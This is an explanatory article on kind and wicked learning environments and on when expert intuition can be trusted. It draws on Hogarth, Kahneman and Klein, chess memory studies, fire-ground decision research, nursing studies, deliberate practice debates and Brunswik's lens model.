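# Kind and wicked learning environments: when expert intuition can be trusted

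## What the distinction says and where it came from

Kind and wicked learning environments are two types of conditions under which people learn from experience. In a kind environment, what people learn from experience matches the situations in which they will later use it, apart from random error. In a wicked one, feedback is missing or misleading, so experience differs systematically from those situations. The psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced the terms in *Educating Intuition* (2001) as part of an answer to the old question of when anyone can rely on an experienced person's quick judgment.

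Experience can make people confident without making them accurate. A fire commander who senses that a building is about to collapse and a trader who senses that a share is about to rise may feel equally sure, but there is far more reason to trust the commander. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009) explain why in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Their reasoning applies to any work that consists of judging, including the recent job of rating AI systems' answers so that developers can train on the ratings.

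### The typhoid doctor

Hogarth illustrated the idea of a wicked environment with a story from the physician and essayist Lewis Thomas. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of a doctor in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century who had a reputation for spotting typhoid fever in its early stages. He believed that the look of the tongue revealed the disease, and felt patients' tongues before making a forecast. His forecasts invariably came true because he went from patient to patient with unwashed hands and infected them. Thomas judged him "a more effective carrier, using only his hands, than Typhoid Mary", the New York cook notorious for spreading the disease.

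The doctor could not have discovered the mistake from experience alone. Each forecast was followed by a clear outcome that matched it, so more years on the ward would only have made the doctor more confident. The missing evidence was what would have happened to the same patients if nobody had touched their tongues.

The story is an anecdote, probably second-hand. Thomas published it in 1983, the year his memoir *The Youngest Science* came out. He was in his fourth year of medical school in 1937, according to *Osler's Razor*, Medawar's review of the memoir. The story makes a mechanism easy to see, but it isn't evidence of how often the mechanism operates.

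### Intuition, cue, validity and feedback

An intuition is a judgment that comes to mind quickly, without awareness of the evidence that produced it. Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, gives the example of a supermarket shopper who expects to pay about $100 and hears the clerk announce a total of $2,376.53. The shopper knows at once that something is wrong, without having added up any prices.

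A cue is an observable feature of a situation that a person can use to infer something unobserved. For the shopper, the cue is how full the cart looks.

Validity is the strength and stability of the relation between the available cues and later outcomes. For a household that buys much the same things every week, a full cart is a fairly valid cue to a large bill. It would be a poor cue for someone who filled the cart with bread one week and champagne the next. Validity is a property of the environment, so it does not depend on whether the shopper notices the cue or how closely they attend to it.

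Feedback is information about whether a judgment was right. A driver who turns the steering wheel sees the car change direction immediately, and so learns how far to turn it. Feedback from other people is less dependable. In another of Hogarth's examples, a person smiles at an acquaintance, the acquaintance smiles back, and the person concludes that the acquaintance likes them. But the acquaintance might not have smiled if the person hadn't smiled first. The error is harmless here, but it is the same one the typhoid doctor made, because the person's own action produced the evidence.

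### The origin of "kind" and "wicked"

Hogarth traces the idea to a 1978 analysis he wrote with Hillel Einhorn, which showed that people's own actions can distort the feedback they get even in fairly simple tasks. For instance, someone who takes one course of action usually never finds out what the alternative would have brought. The terms "kind" and "wicked" came in the 2001 book. At that stage the distinction depended only on feedback, and an environment was kind if it gave accurate and timely feedback and wicked if it did not.

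In their later article, Hogarth and colleagues recast the test as a comparison of two settings. The learning setting is the set of cases from which a person learns, and the target setting is the set of cases to which the person applies the lesson. An environment is kind if the two match apart from random error and wicked if they differ systematically. Hogarth and colleagues sort the possible matches and mismatches into six categories. Their newer definition is broader because it recognizes that a person can receive prompt, accurate feedback on every past case and still be misled if future cases are different.

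The labels describe how somebody learns, and it is a mistake to apply them to whole professions. *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*, from the business publication Commoncog, argues this using a passage about emergency-room doctors from Hogarth's book. Many diseases have reliable signs, so medicine offers plenty to learn. But emergency staff rarely see how their treatment turned out, because patients with minor complaints go home to their own doctors and seriously ill patients move to another ward. The essay proposes sending the outcomes back to the emergency room for review, which would make the same job a kinder place to learn. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (Didau, 2015) quotes Hogarth's contrasting case, the meteorologist, who soon learns whether each forecast was accurate.

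Kahneman and Klein name Hogarth as the source of "wicked environments" and retell the typhoid story as his most compelling example, but people often credit the two of them with the terms. Many readers first met the idea in Kahneman and Klein's 2009 article or in David Epstein's popular book *Range*. Commoncog describes coming to it that way before reading Hogarth.

A second confusion comes from the phrase "wicked problems", a term from public planning. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, argued that social policies cannot be "meaningfully correct or false", because a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity to check them against. Hogarth's typhoid doctor had a different problem. Each patient either had the disease at the time of the examination or did not, so a right answer existed, but the doctor's experience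 failed to reveal it. Better feedback would solve that problem, but not Rittel and Webber's, where people disagree about what would count as a right answer.

### Two traditions of research on experts

By the time Hogarth's book appeared, psychologists had been studying expert judgment for half a century, in two communities that drew opposite conclusions about it.

The sceptical line began with Paul Meehl. In a 1954 book, he reviewed about twenty studies that compared forecasts by human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical rules, and found the rules more accurate in almost every case. Daniel Kahneman read the book the following year while serving in a psychological unit of the Israeli army, where his duties included assessing candidates for officer training. He felt that he came to know each candidate and could predict how well they would do, but figures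 from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. Seeing the figures did not weaken this feeling. Kahneman used the term "illusion of validity" for confidence in a judgment that its accuracy does not justify.

In 1969 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran the first study in what became the "heuristics and biases" programme, research into the mental shortcuts people use and the errors they cause. They asked experienced methodologists and statisticians, including two textbook authors, how many cases they would want in various experiments. The respondents answered from intuition and chose badly, breaking rules they certainly knew.

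Research that admires expert intuition goes back to the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who studied chess players in the 1940s. Grandmasters quickly picked out the most promising moves, while mediocre players often never considered them. In the 1980s, Gary Klein and colleagues similarly found that commanders of firefighting crews usually thought of a single workable plan by recognising the kind of fire in front of them.

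Klein's community, which studies "naturalistic decision making", became a movement as a result of a military failure in 1988, when the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake. The US Navy responded with a research programme on decisions under stress. The next year, some thirty researchers who had studied firefighters, nuclear plant controllers, military officers and others met to look for common ground.

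Kahneman and Klein point out that these findings do not contradict each other. Some professionals judge superbly and others badly, and each research community generalised from the ones it had studied. The tasks also differed. A fire commander sees the result of a decision within minutes, while Meehl's judges were predicting outcomes such as academic success and relapse, which take months or years to become known and which the judge may never learn.

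### Two standards of expertise

The communities also meant different things by "expert", and a good part of their quarrel comes down to this.

Researchers in Klein's tradition mostly count someone as an expert if fellow professionals recognise that person as among the best, provided that the consensus reflects real success, even if nobody has measured that success. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters who say that a fire would not have spread so far if one captain had been there instead of another. These researchers judge other practitioners by how close they come to the best ones.

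Researchers in Kahneman's tradition judge professionals against the best possible use of the available information. They use a formula to combine the facts the professional had, then test the formula and the professional on new cases. If the formula predicts better, the professional has fallen short, regardless of what colleagues think.

A person can be an expert compared with peers and still not make full use of the available information. Suppose that novices diagnose 60 cases in 100 correctly, a respected veteran 70, and a simple formula 75. The veteran's methods are worth teaching, but a hospital would do better to use the formula.

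Reputation among colleagues is an unreliable sign of skill, because every profession has people its members consider the best, even a profession where nobody is skilled. The typhoid doctor had such a reputation, and it rested on forecasts that had come true. Comparing experts with a formula is a more reliable test, but researchers often cannot use it. They need a measurable outcome, a sound list of variables and a body of similar cases, and for most decisions at a burning building they have none of these. Researchers have therefore rarely given Klein's commanders the test that Meehl's clinicians failed.

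### What Kahneman and Klein agreed on

Kahneman disliked what he called "angry science", the exchange of hostile critiques and replies in which nobody concedes anything. He wanted opponents to work on the question together instead. In *Adversarial Collaboration* (2022), a lecture on such attempts, he recalls that he invited Klein to look for the boundary between the marvels of intuition and its flaws, and that both men's "tribes" objected. The two spent six or seven years on a joint reading of existing research and ran no experiments together.

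Their conclusion has three parts. Skilled intuition requires an environment of high validity, which they define as one with stable relationships between identifiable cues and later events, or between cues and the outcomes of possible actions. It requires prolonged practice in that environment. And it requires feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Kahneman and Klein call these conditions necessary, and add that where valid cues and good feedback are present, skill will eventually develop in people with enough talent. (The article often counts two conditions, because it treats practice and feedback together as the opportunity to learn.)

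Confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to its accuracy, because the person having it cannot tell whether it comes from skill or from a misleading shortcut. It is safer to consider the environment and the person's history of learning in it. Intuition can also be more reliable for some tasks than for others within the same job. Auditors, for example, may be expert with hard figures such as accounts receivable but much weaker at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it normal in professions.

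Kahneman and Klein did not present these ideas as new, and they credited Hogarth and others with anticipating much of the argument. Their agreement is persuasive because each had spent decades collecting cases that supported his own side, and neither had a motive to concede the other's position.

The wording about feedback leaves a gap, because feedback can be unequivocal and still worthless, as the typhoid doctor's was. Kahneman and Klein deal with such cases separately, as environments whose visible regularities mislead, but a reader who remembers only the three conditions could miss them. Klein closes the gap in a later summary, *Conversations With Kahneman* (2024), written after Kahneman's death, where he says the feedback has to be "accurate and timely".

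The same memoir calls the article's subtitle, "A Failure to Disagree", somewhat misleading, "because we disagreed all the time". Kahneman said much the same. They had agreed on when expert intuition can be trusted, but Klein still admired it and Kahneman was still its critic. Part of the difference was taste, as Klein enjoyed stories in which bureaucratic rules lead to stupid mistakes, while Kahneman enjoyed seeing smug experts fail.

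But part of their disagreement was substantive, and it concerned cases less predictable than chess but more predictable than the stock market. In a McKinsey Quarterly interview about business strategy, Klein said that decisions such as entering a market or buying a company do not take place in high-validity environments, but have enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions and then examine them. Kahneman was warier of intuition about any problem the expert had not met many times before, and advised executives to delay forming an intuition for as long as possible. They also disagreed about checklists. Klein thought them useful for repetitive work in predictable settings, such as a pilot's preparation for take-off, and less useful where a situation is ambiguous and somebody has to judge which rule applies. Kahneman thought people needed checklists most in uncertain situations,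 as a guard against overconfidence.

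## How practice turns into intuition

Kahneman and Klein differed over how much to admire expert intuition, but they both accepted Herbert Simon's explanation of it. Simon, an economist and psychologist who studied chess players, wrote in 1992 that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A situation provides a cue, the cue gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and the information provides the answer.

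On this view, a nurse who senses that a baby is ill is doing much the same thing as someone who notices that a friend looks tired, or a small child who can tell a dog from a cat. The child relies on real differences between the animals without being able to say what they are. This kind of recognition requires memories, and an environment without regularities would provide no useful ones.

People acquire some of this knowledge without trying. Hogarth points out that they can estimate how often they have seen something, although they never set out to keep count. Other skills take deliberate effort at first and become automatic with repetition. Gigerenzer (2023), in *We Know More Than We Can Tell*, gives the example of tying shoelaces, which a child learns as a sequence of movements. Once the skill is automatic, thinking about the movements can disrupt it. Hogarth believes that most people underestimate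 how many of their mental skills developed this way.

### Memory for chess positions

The best-known evidence for Simon's account comes from chess. De Groot had found that masters considered no more moves than weaker players did, but could look at a position for five seconds and then rebuild it almost perfectly from memory. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. The positions came from published games and had about 25 pieces. The players looked at each one for five seconds, then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. On the first attempt the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four.

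The players also saw boards on which the same pieces stood on random squares. On these boards the master had no advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. The master remembered more only when the pieces stood in arrangements that could come from a game, so his advantage was not simply a better memory.

Chase and Simon concluded that strong players see groups of pieces, or "chunks", where beginners see single pieces. Short-term memory holds only about five items, regardless of a player's skill. A master who remembers 20 pieces must therefore be storing them in groups of four or five. The researchers filmed the players and timed the pauses between placing one piece and the next, treating a pause of two seconds or more as the boundary between groups.

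Their master did worse than de Groot's, who had typically put 23 or 24 out of 25 pieces back correctly. He complained that some positions looked "unreasonable" and that others came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. On nine new positions without these problems, he got 81% of the pieces right, against 49% for the club player and 33% for the beginner. He recognised four of the nine positions but remembered them hardly any better than the other five, so his advantage came from familiarity with the kind of position and hardly at all from knowing the particular game.

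This experiment tested only one player at each level, with a handful of random boards, and the master was out of practice. Later experiments confirmed that strong players have a large advantage on real positions, but found that they usually keep a small one on random boards too. Familiarity also helps beginners, who rebuilt real positions more accurately than random ones in a recent experiment described in PsyPost's *Pattern recognition drives early chess skill development*.

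Chase and Simon estimated that a chess master knows between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns, which take about a decade of serious play to acquire. They inferred the number, since nobody can count the patterns in a player's memory. Later research found that players remember a position less well when they see its mirror image. A pattern therefore seems to include its place on the board, so players have to learn the same group of pieces separately in another corner, which is consistent with such a large number.

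To explain how memory for positions helps a master choose good moves, the theory supposes that a familiar pattern brings to mind moves that suit it, so that the master starts with good candidates. Masters still calculate ahead, and psychologists have argued for decades over how much of chess skill comes from calculation and how much from recognition.

### How fire commanders decide

Commanders at a fire have far less time than most chess players. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, studied how commanders choose a course of action and found that they rarely felt they were choosing between options. The researchers had expected time pressure to make commanders narrow the choice to two options and compare those. They had thought this hypothesis radical, but it was too cautious.

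The researchers called their explanation the recognition-primed decision model. In this model, the commander first recognises a situation as a familiar type, such as a fire climbing a vertical shaft. Recognition brings a goal, cues to watch, an expectation of what will happen next and a usual response. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out that response in the building at hand. If the response seems likely to work, the commander gives the order. If there is a problem, the commander tries to fix the plan, and if that fails, imagines the next most typical response. The commander never has to compare two plans, and always has one ready if the fire forces a decision.

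A rescue from a highway overpass shows the sequence. A woman had jumped and was hanging, semi-conscious, on the metal supports of a road sign. Two firefighters had climbed out and were holding her arms and legs when the commander arrived. To secure her, he first thought of the standard tool, a harness that snaps on from the front, and imagined putting it on her. She was lying face down, so the crew would have had to turn her over, which was dangerous for everyone on the supports. Fastening the harness from behind would have strained her back.

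He rejected the harness and thought of a rescue strap, the next piece of standard equipment, but it had the same drawback. He then looked for another way to use the strap and found none simple enough to explain to the crew. Finally he remembered the belt that firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder. It goes on easily from behind and has only one buckle. He imagined using it, saw no problem and sent for it. He considered four ideas, one after another, in less than a minute.

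The belt failed because ladder belts are made to fit firefighters in heavy coats. The woman was slender, so she slipped through and fell, luckily into the arms of a second crew on a ladder below. The commander realised afterwards that a rope tied to her wrists would have been simpler and better. He hadn't thought of it because firefighters no longer consider rope a main rescue tool. Through recognition, he had quickly found a plan that looked workable but wasn't the best one.

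The model also covers cases where a situation stops looking familiar. In another incident, an officer led a crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what seemed to be the source of the fire, with little effect. The house was becoming very hot and strangely quiet. He didn't know what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues inferred that he had reacted to a combination of heat, quiet and ineffective water that didn't match the fires he knew.

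### What the interviews can and cannot show

Klein and colleagues based the model on interviews with 26 officers, who had 23 years of experience on average. In an interview of about two hours, each officer described a difficult or unusual incident, usually from the past year. The officer first told the story without interruption. The interviewers then put the events on a timeline and went back through it, asking what the officer had seen, known and considered at each point where a different action had been possible.

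The study covered 156 decision points from 32 incidents. At 127 of these points, the officer recognised a familiar type of situation and acted accordingly. Officers compared options in fewer than 12% of cases, and most decisions took less than a minute.

The exception was a fire at an oil pumping station that burned for a week. The local fire chiefs had never seen anything like it. Without relevant memories to draw on, they had to reason like beginners, and they debated their options at length. They succeeded largely because they brought in consultants with experience of such fires, who saw at once what to do.

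Interviews of this kind have weaknesses. The officers were relying on memory, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. The interviewers had to work out what the alternatives had been, and sometimes suggested options that only a novice would consider. Nobody formally tested whether two coders would classify the same decision alike. Klein and colleagues presented the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model.

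The largest gap is that the researchers studied how commanders decide, not whether they decide correctly, though they did find errors of judgment in some of the incidents. According to Kahneman and Klein, researchers have since described the same process among military commanders, system designers and managers of offshore oil installations. That makes the description more credible, but it doesn't show how often the first plan is a good one.

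Sport and games allow a better test, because researchers can score the choices. Gigerenzer describes an experiment in which experienced handball players watched a short clip of a match, named the first action that came to mind, and then had extra time to study the frozen picture. When they changed their minds, their new choice was usually worse. Chess masters' first idea was nearly always their best, and time pressure did not harm their choices, but less experienced players chose worse moves when hurried. These results support the claim that practice makes good options come to mind first, at least where the rules are fixed and the situations recur.

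### Nurses who noticed infection early

Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used similar interviews in a neonatal intensive care unit, where some nurses could tell that a premature baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. Their study covered 22 nurses with an average of 13 years' experience, according to *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues*, a later study of firefighters. The nurses could not tell the interviewers how they knew.

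The interviewers learned more when they asked about particular babies. They went through what had happened in each case and identified a range of cues and patterns, some of which had not appeared in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the reverse of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who had learned from adult patients could have misread them.

In *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) studied how nurses detect necrotizing enterocolitis, an infection that destroys part of a newborn's bowel and kills 20% to 40% of the babies who get it. She asked each nurse for a case in which the nurse had correctly suspected the disease, one in which the suspicion had been wrong, and one in which the nurse had missed the early signs. Including errors matters because successful hunches alone would make any group look skilled.

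Militello marked each point in the story where the nurse's assessment changed, and noted which cues were present and how worried the nurse was. Almost every early sign, such as a slightly swollen belly, can have a harmless explanation. Experienced nurses checked any such sign against the baby's own chart and watched for others. One or two early bowel signs made them more watchful. Two or more, together with signs of infection such as a change in colour or activity, usually made them call a doctor or senior nurse. The textbooks tended to list the signs without separating early ones from late ones.

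Cues that researchers have put into words can be taught. Crandall and another colleague confirmed the infection cues with nurses at a second hospital and built a training programme for new nurses. Kahneman and Klein say the programme spread widely through the profession. *Leveraging the Critical Decision Method to Develop Simulation-Based Training* (Patterson, Militello and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar project for doctors, whose shorter training hours gave them less contact with critically ill patients. The researchers interviewed 14 physicians, from interns to senior faculty, and used the results to design simulations in which novices could encounter the cues of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

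The interviews did not measure how often nurses were right. A later study, *Clinician observation of physiological trend monitoring to identify late-onset sepsis*, tested accuracy on a narrower task. Clinicians looked only at graphs from babies' monitors and judged which babies had developed sepsis. The typical clinician classified 67% of the recordings correctly, and 82% when highly confident. Advanced neonatal nurse practitioners did best, but clinicians overall identified only 53% of the infected babies. These results show real skill that falls well short of certainty, although a nurse at the bedside can also see the baby.

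### How much practice, and what kind

How much practice a person needs depends on the skill. Chess masters need an estimated 10,000 hours, while a child needs far fewer than thousands of examples to learn to tell dogs from cats. Militello was surprised to find few differences between her most experienced nurses and a small group with one to three years in intensive care. She suggested that two years of nursing might be enough to learn to assess the disease she studied.

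The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that the type of practice matters more than the time spent on it. In 1993 he and two colleagues introduced the term "deliberate practice" for exercises designed to improve particular aspects of performance, usually set by a teacher, done with full concentration and repeated with immediate feedback. The term excludes playing for pleasure and ordinary work. At a Berlin music academy, they found that the best violin students had accumulated about 7,400 hours of practice alone by the age of 18, compared with 5,300 for good students and 3,400 for those training as music teachers. Ericsson concluded that deliberate practice explained most of the difference between experts and other people.

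Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald challenged this in 2014 by combining the results of 88 studies with more than 11,000 participants. Differences in practice accounted for 26% of the variation in performance in games, 21% in music, 18% in sport, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. A later correction changed the figures slightly but not the pattern. Other factors, perhaps including talent and starting age, must account for the rest.

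Ericsson replied that many of the studies had not measured deliberate practice, because they counted activities such as group training that no teacher had tailored to the individual. In 2019 he and Kyle Harwell reanalysed the studies that met a stricter definition and put the share at 29%, or 61% after a correction for measurement error. Hambrick and Macnamara objected that Ericsson had used the term more loosely in earlier work, and had cited as support some of the kinds of study he now excluded.

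Macnamara and Megha Maitra also repeated the violin study in 2019, with interviewers who did not know which group each student was in. The least accomplished group had practised much less than the others, but the best violinists had practised no more than the good ones.

The critics have the better case against the claim that practice explains nearly everything, since even the 61% depends on a large statistical correction. But their percentages measure how much practice explains the differences between people, not whether anyone can become an expert without it. If everyone in a group had practised for 10,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences between them, even if it had been essential to their skill. The tiny figure for professions is also weak evidence that practice is useless there, because it comes from few studies and professionals spend most of their time doing their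 jobs, which Ericsson would hardly count as practice.

Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald also sorted the activities by how predictable they were. Practice accounted for 24% of the variation in performance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in an aircraft. The comparison is rough, because the activities differ in many other ways, but it fits Simon's account, in which practice helps people store patterns that will come up again.

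## How predictable the environment must be

Kahneman and Klein require an environment of "sufficiently high validity" but give no figure. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's mid-twentieth-century model makes this requirement more exact by separating the accuracy the environment allows from how well the judge uses the available information.

### The lens model

Brunswik started from the fact that people often cannot observe what they want to know and must infer it from cues. In *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained*, Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026) give the example of a tourist in Manhattan whose guide keeps asking how tall the skyscrapers are. The tourist can't measure them, but he can count floors, compare a tower with its neighbours, or think of the building where he lives. In Brunswik's image, these cues are a lens through which the tourist sees the height.

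Each cue has two weights. One is how closely it correlates with height, and the other is how much the tourist relies on it. The tourist will estimate height well if he relies most on the cues that best predict it.

In 1964 several psychologists turned this picture into an equation. To use it, a researcher collects many cases and fits two formulas to the same cues. One formula predicts the true outcomes and the other predicts the judge's estimates. Both are linear, meaning that they multiply each cue by a weight and add up the results. The judge's accuracy is then:

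r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

- r_a is accuracy: the correlation between the judge's estimates and the true outcomes. It is 1 if they go together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relation.
- R_e is the predictability of the environment: the correlation between the true outcomes and the best linear formula for predicting them from the cues.
- R_s is the judge's consistency: the correlation between the judge's estimates and the linear formula that best describes them. It falls below 1 if the judge treats identical cases differently, or uses something that the formula leaves out.
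- G is matching: the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is 1 if the judge weights the cues in the same proportions as the environment does.
- C is the correlation between the errors of the two formulas. It is above 0 if the judge picks up something real that both formulas miss, such as a cue that nobody recorded.

Suppose an admissions officer predicts students' first-year grades from their files. The environment's predictability is 0.6, the officer's matching is 0.9 and consistency is 0.7, and C is 0. The officer's accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.38. If grades and estimates follow a bell curve, the officer would rank the better of two students higher roughly 62 times in 100.

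If the officer applies the same weights to every file, consistency rises to 1 and accuracy to 0.54, or about 68 correct choices in 100. The officer has learned nothing new about students, so the improvement comes only from treating similar files alike. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg got a gain of this kind by replacing clinicians with formulas fitted to their own judgments. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, a meta-analysis of such replacements, plots 365 comparisons and finds that the gain varies widely.

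If the officer also corrects the weights, so that matching is 1, accuracy reaches its maximum of 0.60. The remaining error arises because the files predict the grades imperfectly, so more practice with the same files won't remove it.

Because the terms multiply, skill also adds less accuracy when the environment is less predictable. With a predictability of 0.2, the original officer's accuracy would be 0.13, and an officer with perfect judgment would reach 0.20. Perfecting the officer's judgment would therefore add only 0.07 to accuracy, compared with 0.22 in the first environment.

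This ceiling applies to linear combinations of the cues the researcher measured. An officer can exceed it by noticing something in an interview that isn't in the file. If C were 0.3 in the first example, accuracy would be 0.55 instead of 0.38. So a low R_e can mean that the outcome is unpredictable or that the researcher overlooked a good cue.

### Fifty years of lens model studies

In a 2007 working paper, *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth combined 78 studies of this kind from 1954 to 2006, with 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. The journal version (2008) covers 249 tasks from 86 papers and reaches the same main conclusions.

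In the working paper, accuracy averaged 0.55, predictability 0.79, matching 0.81, consistency 0.80 and C 0.05. People mostly gave the cues about the right weights, and in half the tasks matching was above 0.9. They lost accuracy by applying the weights inconsistently. With perfect consistency, their accuracy would have averaged about 0.64.

People also used the cues about as well in unpredictable tasks as in predictable ones. Neither matching nor consistency had any real correlation with predictability. This is compatible with the idea that skill needs a predictable environment, because matching and consistency measure only how people use the cues. Someone can weight weak cues correctly and still be wrong most of the time. Accuracy did rise with predictability, with a correlation of 0.40.

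The finding also comes mostly from laboratory experiments, which made up about four-fifths of the tasks and usually involved two or three cues. In the 48 field studies, judges were more consistent where the environment was more predictable (a correlation of 0.52). Outside the laboratory, then, low predictability may both lower the ceiling on accuracy and make people use the cues less consistently. But there were few field studies, and the correlation doesn't establish cause.

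In tasks that allowed learning, people's accuracy rose by an average of 0.18 over about 100 trials. Karelaia and Hogarth found that the most useful feedback was information about the task, such as how strongly each cue related to the outcome, and found no evidence that just telling people each outcome helped. One likely reason is that in an uncertain task, a single outcome is weak evidence of whether the judgment was sound.

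Experts were no more accurate than novices. They were more consistent once the analysis allowed for differences between the tasks, but not enough to improve their accuracy. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) found much the same in 49 tasks without feedback, where accuracy averaged 0.37 for experts and 0.40 for students.

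Accuracy varied so much between the tasks behind those averages that they are of little use in deciding whether to trust a particular expert. Weather forecasters' predictions of daily high and low temperatures had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual temperatures. Three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, from biopsy slides, and their ratings had no correlation with how long the patients lived.

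### Validity without certainty

An environment can have high validity even when its outcomes are uncertain. Kahneman and Klein count poker and bridge as high-validity environments, although the best player at the table often loses a hand. The cards follow fixed probabilities, so a player can learn which bets are favourable and do better over time by making them.

Learning takes longer when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a bet at even odds wins 55 times in 100. Someone who makes it ten times has about a one in four chance of ending up behind, and could easily conclude that the bet was bad. After a thousand bets, the chance of being behind is less than one in a thousand. A poker player can see that many hands in a few weeks. The course text *Expertise* suggests that a manager is likely to see far fewer mergers, with clear feedback on each, in a whole career.

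People can learn to use cues that are only sometimes right. In experiments by Scholten and Bröder, which Scholten and colleagues reanalysed, participants saw one to three faces at a time, from a set of four, and predicted one of two outcomes, such as whether a witness was lying. The most favourable face was paired with the truth 80% of the time and the least favourable 20%. Over 246 rounds, participants became faster and more accurate.

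In half the experiment, the pattern was reversed, so that trustworthy-looking faces went with lies. The cues were as valid as before, but people were slower and less accurate. They arrived with an idea of what an honest face looks like and had to unlearn it. How easily people learn a cue therefore depends on more than its validity.

Sometimes people hardly learn at all. In a puzzle that business schools use, a company is worth a random amount between $0 and $100 to its owner, and 50% more to a buyer. The buyer makes an offer without knowing the value, and the owner accepts if it at least matches what the company is worth to him. An offer of $60 therefore succeeds only if the company is worth $60 or less to the owner. In those cases, it is worth an average of $30 to the owner and $45 to the buyer, who loses $15 on average. Every offer above zero loses money on average, so the best offer is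 $0.

*Expertise* describes a 1991 experiment by Ball and colleagues in which 72 MBA students played this game 20 times and saw the result each time. Only five worked out the answer, although the rules never changed. A third of the purchases make a profit, which may have kept the students bidding. The experiment shows that stable rules and quick results don't teach everyone quickly. The course text goes too far in treating it as a case where people met the conditions for expertise and failed to develop any, since 20 rounds are hardly prolonged practice.

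### Professions where experts do well and badly

In *Competence in experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed existing research to compare expert performance across occupations. He found good performance among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists.

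He then looked for features of the work that separated the two groups:

| Experts tend to do well where | Experts tend to do badly where |
|---|---|
| what they judge stays the same | what they judge keeps changing |
| they judge things | they judge people's behaviour |
| experts agree on what they are looking at | experts disagree on what they are looking at |
| problems are more predictable | problems are less predictable |
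| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |
| tasks repeat | each task is unique |
| feedback is available | feedback is unavailable |
| objective analysis is possible | only subjective analysis is possible |
| problems divide into parts | problems do not divide into parts |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare |

Grain inspection has almost every feature in the left-hand column. The grain doesn't change while it is being inspected, each sample is much like the last, and a laboratory can check the inspector's judgment. An admissions officer must predict how a young person will behave over several years, and never learns how the rejected applicants would have done.

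The table describes the two groups well but can't show which features matter, because it has ten features for 21 occupations and the features tend to occur together. Some features also have clear exceptions. Test pilots are on the list of good performers although an aircraft in flight, like a burning building, changes constantly. Other features may result from expertise as much as they cause it. People who understand a subject build instruments and decision aids for it, so an occupation can move from the right-hand column to the left as knowledge improves. *Assessment of expert performance compared across professional domains* (Thomas and Lawrence, 2018) still uses task characteristics to explain why experts in some fields are more skilled than experts in others.

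### Expertise in only part of a job

The three occupations on both lists are examples of fractionated expertise. Auditors show how it arises. An auditor who checks accounts receivable, the money that customers owe a company, can compare the books with invoices and payments, which usually show whether a figure was right. The same kinds of error also recur across companies.

Experience teaches auditors much less about fraud. Fraud is rare, and the people who commit it try to make the books look normal. If auditors learn to notice one trick, a careful fraudster will use another, so the cues change. An auditor who misses a fraud may never find out, and will remember the audit as clean. *Experience, Expertise and Expert-Performance Research in Public Accounting* argues more broadly that experience alone is unlikely to produce expert performance in many public accounting tasks, because of the nature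 of those tasks. It adds that competition does not reliably ensure good work.

Weather forecasters' skill also varies by task. Kahneman and Klein note that they predict temperature and rain better than hail. In the studies Kaufmann and colleagues collected, accuracy was 0.96 for temperature, between 0.71 and 0.74 for rain and snow, and 0.43 for hail. The hail figure comes from a different group of forecasters, who worked only from radar scans, so part of the gap may be due to the information they had.

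A person's profession is therefore weak evidence of whether to trust their intuition on a particular question. Kahneman and Klein believe real expertise includes the ability to notice that a situation is unfamiliar. The fire chiefs at the burning oil station showed this ability when they called in consultants.

### The risk of a circular argument

Calling an environment unpredictable can just restate that its experts fail. Kahneman and Klein come close to doing this with political forecasting. Experts on politics did no better than newspaper readers at long-range forecasts, and Kahneman and Klein infer from the consistency of this failure that the task is impossible. Using that impossibility to explain the failure would be circular.

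Experts can also fail in environments that are quite predictable. One example in the article is baseball scouting, which Michael Lewis described in a 2003 book. Scouts had every opportunity to learn which players would succeed, but they gave too much weight to a player's looks and overlooked variables that mattered. Anyone who judged baseball's predictability by the scouts' record would have underestimated it.

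The solution is to find evidence that doesn't depend on the experts, such as R_e in the lens model, which a researcher can calculate from cues and outcomes alone. If a formula predicts well, the environment must be at least that predictable, even if the experts predict badly.

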